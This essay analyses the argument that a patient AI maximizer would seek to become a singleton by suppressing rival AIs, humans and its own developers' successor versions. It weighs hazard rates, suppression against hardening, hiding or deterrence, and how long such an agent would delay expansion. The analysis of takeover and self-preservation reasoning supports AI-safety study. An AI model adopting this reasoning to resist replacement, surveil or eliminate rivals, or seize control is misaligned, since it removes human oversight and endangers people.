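# Why a patient AI might want no rivals: singleton formation as a security goal

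## What are a singleton and a patient maximizer?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, secure enough that no one can overthrow it. According to one argument in AI safety, a patient AI agent, meaning one that cares about the far future as much as the present, would put a very high value on becoming that agency, chiefly by stopping competing AI projects. On this argument, it would do so before it began to gather resources on a large scale. The question is whether that conclusion follows, and for what kind of agent.

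### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, he describes a singleton's top agency as having two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

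Whether something counts as a singleton depends partly on which other agents can reach it. A government of the whole Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies or alien civilizations could reach it. But many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine (one far beyond human intellectual ability) could also be one, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also includes cases with no ruler in the ordinary sense. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers, and enough people adopt it that the holdouts find it in their interest to join. If the code spreads everywhere and directs behaviour closely enough, the code and its adherents together make up the "agency".

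A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic. It could contain a huge variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. At the other extreme, the LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* mentions a singleton that destroys the civilization it came from.

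Bostrom grouped these examples together because they can all solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, or prevent a competition for space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for. But if it goes bad, everything does, because no neighbouring state is left to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One route he named is an AI breakthrough that gives a single agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. He added that a singleton might last forever once it forms.

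Bostrom was mostly asking what a singleton would mean for humanity. The argument about patient AI is about how being a singleton would benefit the agent itself. For that question, the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy matters more than the ability to control its domain. An agent can have both abilities without using them much, so one that wanted only to be safe might do little more than make sure no rival could ever challenge it. A "rival" is any agent with different goals that contests control or could come to do so, including an AI that its developers have not finished building.

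### What a discount rate does

Discounting converts a future result into its worth today. *Discounting 101* (Prest, 2020) gives the formula as PV = FV/(1 + r)^t, where FV is the future value, PV the present value, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. Because t is the exponent, small differences in the rate lead to large differences in present value over long periods. In Prest's example, a payment of $1,000 in 200 years is worth $2.71 today at 3% and only $0.39 at 4%.

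As an illustration, the table applies the formula to a result 100 years away. Its last column shows the effective horizon, a measure from *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006). This is the length of time, starting now, that holds half of the total weight an agent puts on the future.

| Yearly discount rate | Worth today of 100 units due in 100 years | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
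| 5% | 0.76 | about 14 years |
| 1% | 37 | about 70 years |
| 0% | 100 | none |

An agent that discounts the future at 5% a year has almost no reason to care who controls the world a century from now. At 1% it has a fair amount of reason, but over 1,000 years 100 units still shrink to less than 0.005 of a unit. Future value keeps its full weight over any delay only if the rate is zero. Game theorists usually express the same thing as a discount factor, the weight of the next period relative to this one. For a discount rate r, the factor is 1/(1 + r), so rates of 5%, 1% and 0% give factors of about 0.95, 0.99 and 1.

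Among the reasons people discount the future, Prest lists impatience, the expectation of being richer later (so that an extra dollar will matter less), and the return that money in hand can earn. Only impatience concerns time itself. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, whom Prest quotes, wrote in 1928 that discounting future generations merely because they come later "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". An agent with no impatience can still prefer a factory today to the same factory in ten years, because today's factory can build more factories in the meantime.

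### The patient maximizer and the endless future

A patient maximizer is an agent that maximizes its expected goal achievement and gives later results the same weight as earlier ones. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard example of a maximizer is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If it is also patient, it values a paperclip made a million years from now as much as one made today.

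Patience in this sense does not imply being slow or mild. A patient maximizer may act quickly if it would permanently lose something by waiting. The definition also doesn't specify whether twice as many paperclips are twice as good. An agent might value each extra paperclip less than the last and still not care when they arrive.

A zero discount rate creates a technical problem. If the future never ends, a policy that yields one unit a year and a policy that yields two both add up to infinity. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that standard summation has only one positive infinity, so it has to treat the two totals as equal. Other streams oscillate and have no total. Believing that the future is probably finite doesn't help much. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total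 of every option infinite or undefined, so the goal of maximizing the total gives the agent no guidance.

One repair is to compare policies by their average reward per period in the long run. This average is usually finite, but it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods, so a million wasted years would not change it. Jonsson (2017) gives this standard criticism in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. Hutter describes another failure, in which an agent gets a single reward when it chooses to stop waiting. The reward is 1/2 in the second period, 2/3 in the third, 3/4 in the fourth and so on, so waiting one more period always increases it slightly. The longer the lifetime over which the agent averages, the longer it waits, and in the limit it waits forever and gets nothing.

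Another repair is to prefer whichever policy has a running total that eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead, but sometimes neither does. In an example adapted from Jonsson, one stream gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another gives 1 and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 5, so the lead switches every period. Comparing the long-run averages of the running totals makes this case a tie, and for problems with finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy under this rule. Ord instead enlarges the number system. In his method, 1 + 1 + 1 + … has a definite infinite value and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has exactly twice that value, although some oscillating sums stay indeterminate.

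An agent that needs matter and energy to achieve its goal may not need to discount the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a paper on planning under uncertainty, notes that discounting is unnecessary when the problem itself keeps the total bounded. Physics may bound the total for a paperclip maker. In Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a colonizing AI spreads outwards at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining regions out of reach. If that is right, the stock of resources is huge but finite, and the agent can rank its options by how much of the stock it expects to use for its goal. Timing matters only if waiting would lose some of the stock. If the agent lost control to a rival, it would lose whatever part of the stock it had not yet used. The difficulty that Tarsney and Wilkinson raise returns, though,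 if the agent gives any credence to a physics in which production can go on forever.

### Power for resources and power for security

The usual explanation for why an agent with an arbitrary goal would want power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals serve most final goals. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are there unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom restated the idea, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An AI that computes digits of pi and an AI that makes paperclips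 have different goals, but both do better with more energy, and both fail if someone switches them off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

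Bostrom discusses stopping rivals in his conclusions rather than under a separate heading. He writes that an agent with a goal like computing pi has reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources "and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". Such an agent has reason to want power both to have more resources and to be safe from everyone else. The argument about singletons depends on the second reason.

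The desire for resources and the desire for self-protection are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same act. Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats and are certainly physical resources. An agent can also use extra resources to build backups and defences. But Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists the two separately, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot wants money and computing power because they improve its chess, and it wants to stop anyone from unplugging it because it can't win games while unplugged. Much of what Omohundro includes under self-protection, such as sturdier hardware, redundant storage and copies in different places, involves no action against anyone. But if the robot expects a particular engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it also has a reason to stop that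 engineer permanently.

A rival with few resources can still matter a great deal to an agent because of the threat it poses. Suppose the agent holds 99% of all reachable resources, the rival holds the other 1%, and there is a one in ten chance that the rival will someday take everything. Seizing the rival's resources would add at most one percentage point to the agent's holding. Removing the threat, without taking any resources, would raise the agent's expected holding from 89.1% to 99%, a gain nearly ten times as large.

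That is only so if the two are in conflict, and one agent's power over outcomes doesn't always come at another's expense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have chosen the toppings alone. Each has complete power over the result, and no one is worse off for it. Once they want different things and won't defer, Tarsney thinks, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, since one friend gets the outcome they want only if the others lack the power to prevent it. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

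Bostrom's conclusion that a wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence to colonize space doesn't settle this either, because he draws it for a superintelligent singleton, an agent that already faces no significant rivals. He says that for a superintelligence that cannot rule out others like itself, strategic considerations complicate the reasons to expand in ways that nobody yet fully understands. His case for expansion also doesn't require a patient agent. Discounting reduces the present value of both what a later space probe would bring in and the resources used to send it, so even an agent that discounts would keep expanding.

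### An idealized agent

The patient maximizer is idealized in both its maximizing and its patience. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he doubts the common defence that optimization will weed out every other kind of agent because the others can be led into sure losses. Thorstad thinks it may not be obvious that AI agents are well modelled as having and optimizing goals at all. As for patience, reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and according to Hutter the standard approach weights each later reward by a factor below 1. He estimates that an agent with a factor of 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. A training discount doesn't fix what the finished system will care about, but it gives no reason to expect a discount rate of zero. Whether any existing or likely AI system resembles a patient maximizer is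 a separate, empirical question.

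## Why would not discounting the future make rivals so important?

A permanent defeat costs an agent everything it would have achieved afterwards. An agent that gives later results full weight therefore loses more from such a defeat than an agent that discounts them. That is a reason to fear defeat. To turn it into a reason to stop every rival, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent's goal has no end date, so another year in control is always worth having.
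2. A stronger rival could permanently end the agent's pursuit of its goal.
3. The agent can lower its hazard rate by suppression. The hazard rate is the chance per year of permanently losing control to a rival, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppression is any action that stops rivals from arising or from becoming able to contest control, from monitoring them to destroying them.
4. Suppression lowers the hazard rate more cheaply than hardening, hiding, deterrence or distance.
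5. Nothing in the agent's goals forbids suppression.

The argument depends most on the claim about cost, because an agent could accept everything else on the list and still decide to build strong defences and leave its rivals alone.

The argument also weakens if any of the other assumptions is false. Suppose the agent needs only ten years to achieve its goal and has a 1% chance of being defeated each year. It can expect about 9.5 years of work, so perfect safety would add only half a year. But some goals that look finite aren't. An agent that wants a monument to stand forever has to keep guarding it after building it.

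Suppose defeat is temporary, and an agent that has lost control has a 1% chance each year of winning it back. If its chance of losing control is also 1% a year, it will be in control half the time in the long run. Lowering the chance of loss to 0.01% raises that share to 99%, which roughly doubles what the agent achieves. If defeat were final, the same reduction would multiply what it achieves by 100.

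Patience gives an agent no reason to suppress rivals if suppression doesn't lower the hazard, perhaps because it provokes more rivals than it removes. An agent whose goals include the welfare or freedom of others might also refuse to suppress rivals, however much safer that would make it.

### Early statements of the argument

Part of the argument appears in a note on singletons that Bostrom wrote in 2005, based on informal remarks from 2002, and published in a philosophy journal in 2006. He wrote that a leader could stop others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". He didn't argue there that a leader would do so, and the remark has nothing to do with patience.

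Comments on LessWrong make the motive clearer. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published objections to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI safety. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he believed that AI tools are safer than AI agents, and that the institute was adding to the danger by encouraging people to build agents. In the discussion of his objections, one commenter argued that any general AI that lets another arise will have to fight constantly for its life and its goals, and will eventually lose. The commenter thought becoming a singleton was the obvious stable solution.

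The same discussion includes a second argument, based on AIs' uncertainty about one another's goals. An AI with unfriendly goals is as frightening to other AIs as it is to people, so any AI would try to keep others from gaining dangerous power unless it was very sure of their goals, now and in the future.

Another participant asked whether becoming a singleton might take too many resources or conflict with the AI's own values. Someone replied that it might, and that the analysis held only with all else equal. They also admitted that their confidence that the resources required wouldn't stop such an AI might be an unexamined habit of thought. The premise about resources was therefore already the doubtful one in this early version.

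### The arithmetic of a steady hazard

Suppose the agent gains a steady value v for each year it stays in control. A year in the distant future counts for less than v today for two reasons. The agent discounts it, at rate r, and the agent may lose control before it arrives, at hazard rate h. With continuous compounding, discounting leaves value t years away with a fraction e^(−rt) of its weight, and the agent has a chance e^(−ht) of still being in control by then. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r+h)t). Adding this up over all future time gives

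total = v/(r + h).

If the agent instead counts value in whole years, starting now, the total is 1 + r times as large. When r is 0, both methods give a total of v/h, where 1/h is the average number of years the agent would stay in control.

As an illustration, the table sets v at 1 and cuts the hazard rate from 1% to 0.01%.

| Discount rate | Total at 1% hazard | Total at 0.01% hazard | Total multiplied by |
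|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7 | 20.0 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 10 |
| 0% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

For an agent that discounts at 5%, even perfect safety would add little more, because its total can never exceed v/r, which is 20. A patient maximizer has no such ceiling, and it doubles its total each time it halves the hazard.

The two agents would therefore pay very different prices for the same protection. Suppose cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.01% costs a fixed share of output every year. The agent that discounts at 5% would give up at most about 16.5% of its output, while the patient maximizer would give up as much as 99%. (Paying by delaying its growth is a separate calculation.)

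But r and h enter the formula in the same way, so a danger that the agent cannot reduce has the same effect as impatience. If accidents pose a 1% annual hazard to a patient maximizer whatever it does about rivals, cutting the hazard from rivals from 1% to 0.01% lowers its overall hazard from 2% to 1.01%. This roughly doubles its total instead of multiplying it by 100. An agent has the extreme motive in the bottom row of the table only if its discount rate is zero and it has nearly everything else that could destroy it under control.

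A patient AI may also face dangers from within its own system. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether a single agent or system of values could define the whole future, or even stay coherent within a limited sphere of influence. If the agent's copies, successors or subordinates can drift away from its goal, they become rivals too, and shutting down every outside AI project would not remove them.

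Uncertainty about the hazard has the opposite effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, discusses estimates of humanity's yearly chance of extinction, which economists use as a discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern put it at 0.1%, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's.

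With no other discounting, the formula gives an expected future of 1,000 years for an annual hazard of 0.1% and 10,000 years for a hazard of 0.01%. If the two hazards are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.018%. A patient agent that is unsure how dangerous its world is will therefore give most weight to the possibility that the world is fairly safe, because most of its expected future lies there and it would lose the most to a rival in that case.

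### Why the hazard has to keep falling

Even a hazard rate of 0.01% a year leaves only about a 10^−43 chance of lasting a million years, according to *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, which criticizes a model of human extinction that assumes this rate. Under any constant hazard rate above zero, the chance of lasting forever is exactly zero.

An agent that wants some chance of lasting forever needs a hazard that keeps falling fast enough for its total over all future time, X, to be finite. The chance of never losing control is e^(−X), which is zero if X is infinite. The table shows three hazards that all start at 1% a year, where t is the number of years from now.

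| Hazard rate in year t | Rate after 900 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 1% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 1/(100 + t) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100/(100 + t)² | 0.01% | 37% | 37% |

In the middle row, the hazard shrinks towards zero so slowly that its sum grows without limit, and the agent is certain to lose control eventually. In the bottom row, the sum is 1, so the agent has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of keeping control forever.

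An agent can have a very large expected total without any chance of lasting forever. In the middle row, its expected number of years in control is infinite even though its defeat is certain. And if physics limits the stock of matter and energy, the agent only has to last until it has used that stock. But an agent that could use resources for billions of years would still need its yearly hazard to become extremely small and stay that way.

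This is the best case for removing the source of rivals as well as defeating each one. Suppose a serious challenger appears once a century and the agent has a 99.9% chance of winning each contest. It has a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000 contests and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The LessWrong commenter who said such an AI would eventually lose was right about an agent in this position, but an agent avoids this risk if no challengers ever appear.

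Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found a similar pattern in arguments about human extinction. In his simple model, each century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk. Removing all the risk from one century adds one century's worth of value, however high the risk was. Reducing today's risk is enormously valuable only if risk soon falls to a low level and stays there.

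The same holds for an agent with a constant 1% chance each year of losing control to rivals. It can expect to stay in control for 100 years. If it makes one year perfectly safe and the risk then returns to 1%, it gains one year. If the risk will instead be 0.01% from the second year onwards, making the first year safe adds about 100 years. Defeating a rival is therefore worth a lot to a patient agent only if new rivals won't replace it.

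According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often mistakenly model a reduction in cumulative risk over the whole future, when they should model a reduction in risk in a single century. It would be the same mistake to argue for a singleton by assuming that one victory over one rival brings a hundredfold gain. Only something that keeps working, such as permanent control over who can build an advanced AI, could produce a gain that large.

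An agent could also lower the hazard without preventing rivals, by growing stronger between contests. If its chance of losing starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with each new contest, it has a 99.8% chance of never losing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a comparable effect for human civilization, where new technology can lower the danger from existing technology by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

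Prevention has to meet the same condition. If a system for detecting rival projects has a fixed chance each year of missing one that goes on to win, the agent will eventually lose. Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might last forever depends on surveillance and other security technology being able to prevent internal challenges.

### How rivals differ from natural hazards

The formula treats a rival like an asteroid, something that strikes with a certain chance each year. A rival is worse because it can study the agent's defences and attack whichever is weakest, so strong defences elsewhere don't help. Backups also work less well against a rival. If ten copies of the agent each have a 10% chance of being destroyed by unrelated accidents, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10 billion. But if a rival finds one flaw that all ten share, it can destroy them together.

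Rivals, unlike asteroids, also grow. An AI project left alone for ten years may become far more capable, and stopping it will then probably take more resources. An agent that expects this has a reason to act while a project is unfinished and can't resist.

Rivals can also copy ideas. The first advanced AI proves that advanced AI is possible, and its methods may leak. If one project is stopped, others still have the knowledge. A rival could even come from the agent's own developers. If they plan to replace the agent with a new version that has a slightly different goal, the new version is a rival to the old one.

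In other ways a rival is easier to deal with than an asteroid, because it responds to what the agent does. It might accept a deal, be afraid to attack, or lose interest if it can get what it wants elsewhere. The agent's behaviour can therefore lower the hazard rate, but an attempt at suppression can raise it by giving other agents a new reason to fight.

### Is suppression the cheapest protection?

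Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, defends something close to the premise about cost. His main point is that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the biosphere and the sun for energy. His second reason is that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another. He argues that killing everyone would be easier for the AI than making all its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next, or running a monitoring system that people constantly tried to subvert.

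In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed how many resources it would take to guard against humans. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. Another commenter thought that assigning several superintelligent AI police to each human would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. These are rough guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, well-policed humans pose a tiny risk even to a patient agent. An agent that ran a one in a billion risk of losing control every century could still expect to stay in control for about 100 billion years.

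Both sides describe a form of suppression, since policing people so that they can never build a competing AI is also suppression. They disagree about whether the AI would need to kill anyone to achieve it. If Christiano is right about the resources required, suppression could take few resources and still leave people alive. That supports the premise about resources but weakens the case that suppression has to be destructive.

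The alternatives to suppression all leave the rival free to grow:

- Hardening makes each attack less likely to succeed, and it protects against accidents as well. But the agent has to keep its defences ahead of rivals whose progress it doesn't control, and it may not find out that it has fallen behind until it loses.
- Hiding is cheap for a small agent. It gets harder as the agent uses more energy and matter, so an agent that stays hidden may have to give up most of what it wanted to be safe for.
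- Deterrence works if a rival believes the agent's threats, cares about what it would lose and can't disarm the agent first. A rival that expects to be much stronger in ten years may simply wait.
- Distance could do something that the others can't. Because the universe is expanding, an agent with a colony far enough away would eventually have one place where no outside rival could ever attack it. But the journey takes a very long time, and a rival starting from the same planet can send probes of its own.

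Suppression lets an agent act early, when a rival may be only a few people with a plan. How hard this is depends on how far ahead the agent is and how many places a rival could come from. An agent that is vastly more capable than everyone else and can see what they are all doing might find it easy. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force could have drawbacks and risks if opponents still had significant power.

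Soares traced part of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. Soares suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage easily enough to keep any fight over resources short. Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be a conflict between powerful AI systems, in which one grabs resources or moves faster in order to win. So suppressing rivals looks easiest while they pose little threat, and harder the stronger they already are.

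### From "rivals are dangerous" to "no rivals at all"

How many rivals the agent should suppress depends on what else threatens it, even if suppression is usually the protection that takes the fewest resources. Suppose ten strong rivals pose a combined hazard of 1% a year, a thousand weak ones pose a combined 0.01%, and accidents pose 0.1%. Stopping the ten strong rivals raises a patient maximizer's expected time in control from 90 years to 909. Stopping the thousand weak ones as well raises it only to 1,000. That last 10% might not justify the resources needed to watch a thousand potential rivals forever. If the agent had eliminated accidents, though, stopping the weak rivals would remove its only remaining hazard, and would be worth any share of its yearly output short of all of it.

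The agent could also deal with rivals without eliminating them. Another agent stops being a rival if its goals change to match or if it loses any prospect of contesting control. One of the LessWrong commenters listed destroying other agents, altering their goals and securing their reliable cooperation as ways to deal with interference. Other agents can also be useful. Commenters on Soares's essay suggested that an AI might gain from trading with people or studying them. They also mentioned that it might be unsure how other powerful beings would respond if it destroyed humanity.

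An AI that tries to suppress its rivals might fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI deciding whether to attack would compare the value it expects from cooperating with the value it expects from attacking, including the chance of failure. An AI that is unsure of winning therefore has less reason to attack. He suggests making cooperation more attractive by building AI systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. That wouldn't work on a patient maximizer that always wants more, but it might work on an AI that cares about resources only up to some point.

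*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to make a broader case against the step. Powerful agents that share an environment often settle into arrangements other than subjugation or eradication, and the essay argues that even an AI with goals different from ours would most likely do things such as cooperate with people or deliberately avoid them. This is good evidence that coexistence can be stable, but weaker evidence about a patient maximizer, because animals don't plan for the next billion years and their competitors can't become a thousand times stronger in a decade. A biologist would consider an arrangement stable if it had a one in a million chance of breaking down each year, but an agent that could lose everything in a breakdown would still have a reason to look for something safer.

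The agent's values may settle the matter without any of these calculations. Christiano pointed out that if an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving people alive, even a very slight preference for or against their survival would outweigh the incidental gains from killing them. He thought such preferences were plausible because he expected most minds to have messy preferences. But a preference for having others around doesn't necessarily protect rivals. In the LessWrong discussion, someone proposed an AI that wants the universe to contain as many distinct intelligences as possible, which would seem to welcome other AIs. Someone else replied that it might achieve this more efficiently by destroying any other AIs and filling the universe with slightly different minds too simple to challenge it.

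## How much delay would it accept to be rid of rivals?

A patient maximizer that delays its expansion loses only the resources that physically go to waste in the meantime. Galaxies pass out of reach as the universe expands, and stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light. To decide how long to spend suppressing rivals before it expands, the agent has to compare these losses with the risk that suppression would remove.

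### What a year of delay costs

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, to calculate how many galaxies remain within reach. Anything that leaves Earth today, even at the speed of light, can only ever affect the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years. Measured relative to the galaxies, that radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, and about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable.

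A delay of one year loses about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies. A delay of a million years loses 0.02%, 100 million years loses 2%, and a billion years loses about 20%. These percentages are nearly the same for probes at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, although slower probes reach far fewer galaxies in total.

The same loss looks enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, wrote that the relative loss is what matters, although the receding galaxies might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste". The relative loss is also what matters to a patient maximizer, because it chooses between gambles over the whole stock of resources.

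Unused starlight adds little to the loss from delay. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. An agent that could build a power source of that kind would lose little by leaving starlight unused. An agent that could use only starlight would lose more, but it couldn't avoid most of that loss, because even at the speed of light its probes would need about 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies in range. In *Astronomical waste*, an essay that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, Christiano (2013) used the age of the universe to argue that accessible value shrinks by at most about one part in 10 billion a year, the same order of magnitude as Ord's figure.

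For some goals, waiting before using the resources would even help. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing, though he warns that hardware may not work at such temperatures and that other researchers have questioned the strategy. An AI that wants digits of pi might therefore collect matter early but wait to compute with it. It would then have to guard a huge unused stock for hundreds of billions of years, and would lose all of it if a rival took over.

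### Carrying Bostrom's argument over to an AI

Bostrom's paper tells utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, what humanity should do. It begins with the case for hurrying. If each second of delay in colonizing space prevents trillions of lives, faster technological progress looks better than almost anything else. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of colonization only by years or decades, so any effect on whether it happens outweighs the effect on when. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

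According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase now typically mean the cost of failed expansion, not of delayed expansion.

The argument requires a measure of value that adds up goods across the whole future, without discounting later ones or valuing each additional one less. A patient paperclip maximizer has such a measure, with paperclips in place of lives. But while the catastrophe for humanity might be an AI taking over, the catastrophe for the AI is a takeover by a rival, which may be humanity.

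Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They can't accept unlimited delay for the sake of safety, because people alive today may die of old age before they benefit. An AI whose goal was to help particular living people would have the same problem. Even if it didn't otherwise prefer sooner to later, it could have good reason not to spend 200 years getting rid of its rivals.

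Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* comes closer to the AI case. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes his "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents. Bostrom asks what abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe. But this singleton has already dealt with its rivals, so we can't infer from its patience how long it would have spent on them.

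The LessWrong post *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* considers what a superintelligence would lose by delaying. It assumes that creating value requires energy, so any delay in harnessing energy works against the AI's goal, and the AI must trade off sustaining the people on Earth against expanding. At Ord's rate, though, a century's delay would forfeit only one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, so the AI would lose very little by spending a century on anything that improved its chances even slightly.

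### The exchange rate between delay and risk

Let p be the chance that a rival takes everything, c the fraction of the agent's prospects that each year of delay costs, and T the number of years it waits. For short delays, the agent can expect to get

(1 − p)(1 − cT)

of what it could have had with no risk and no delay. If p is small, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01/c years. At Ord's figure, c is one in five billion, which gives 50 million years. Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is a more cautious estimate of the same quantity.

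An agent that discounts at 1% a year loses about 1% of the value of its prospects with each year of delay, so it would wait only about one year for the same percentage point. At 0.1% it would wait about ten years, and at 5% about two and a half months. Bostrom noted that his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but these figures suggest that the rate would have to be very low for delays of more than a few decades.

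An AI might also wait to build faster probes. The volume that probes can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so going from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would bring about 6% more galaxies within reach. On Ord's figures, that gain would justify a delay of around 300 million years.

### Why the actual wait is much shorter

The exchange rate gives the longest delay the agent would accept for a given gain in safety. The delay actually needed may be much shorter. An agent willing to wait millions of years has no reason to do so if it can remove most of the risk in a few decades.

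As an illustration, suppose the agent faces a 10% chance of losing everything to rivals if it expands at once, and that every ten years of suppression first would halve this chance. After t years, the risk is

p(t) = 0.1 × 2^(−t/10).

The agent should stop delaying when the loss from another year would outweigh the reduction in risk. The risk, p, falls by about 6.9% of its current level each year, so the agent stops when 0.069p/(1 − p) equals c, the yearly loss from delay. We divide by 1 − p because delay does the agent no harm in the cases where it loses anyway.

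The second column of the table shows the longest delay the agent would accept if the entire 10% risk vanished at the end of it. The other columns show what it would do if the risk halved every ten years.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay worth accepting | Actual wait | Risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 500 million years | about 250 years | about 3 in a billion |
| 0.01% | about 1,050 years | about 61 years | 0.14% |
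| 0.1% | about 105 years | about 28 years | 1.4% |
| 1% | about 11 years | none | 10% |

An agent with a 1% annual discount rate expands immediately. A year spent suppressing rivals first would raise its chance of keeping control from 90% to about 90.7%, a relative gain of about 0.7%, but the delay would reduce the value of the outcome by 1%. The patient maximizer waits about 250 years. Its risk of losing control falls from 10% to 0.3% in the first 50 years, and it spends the other 200 removing what remains. By waiting, it loses about one part in 20 million of the reachable galaxies.

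The size of the stakes has little effect on the wait. If delay lost a thousandth as much value, the patient maximizer would wait only about 100 years longer, because ten more halvings, at one per decade, cut the remaining risk by a factor of about a thousand. Starting from a 50% risk instead of 10% would add about 23 years.

The wait depends far more on how quickly suppression works. If the risk halved every century, the wait would be about 2,200 years. It would be longer still if each halving took more time than the last. Suppose the risk after t years is 1/(10 + t), which also starts at 10% and halves in ten years, but takes another 20 to halve again. The patient maximizer would wait about 70,700 years, while an agent with a 0.1% discount rate would wait about 22. So the argument supports a long period of suppression before expansion, but the figure of 250 years depends on the assumed rate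 of progress and is not a prediction.

### The paradox of endless preparation

If the agent in the illustration lost nothing by waiting, it would prepare forever and never make a paperclip. After 250 years its risk would be about three in a billion, but another ten years would halve it again, so waiting would always look slightly better than starting.

This is the same trap as in Hutter's example of an agent that waits forever for a slightly larger reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has a version that is closer to preparing for expansion, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and it is rewarded only for the holidays. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best by working for 10 and resting for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it does best by working for 100 and resting for 10,000. An immortal agent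 that follows this reasoning keeps putting off the holiday, so its total reward is zero.

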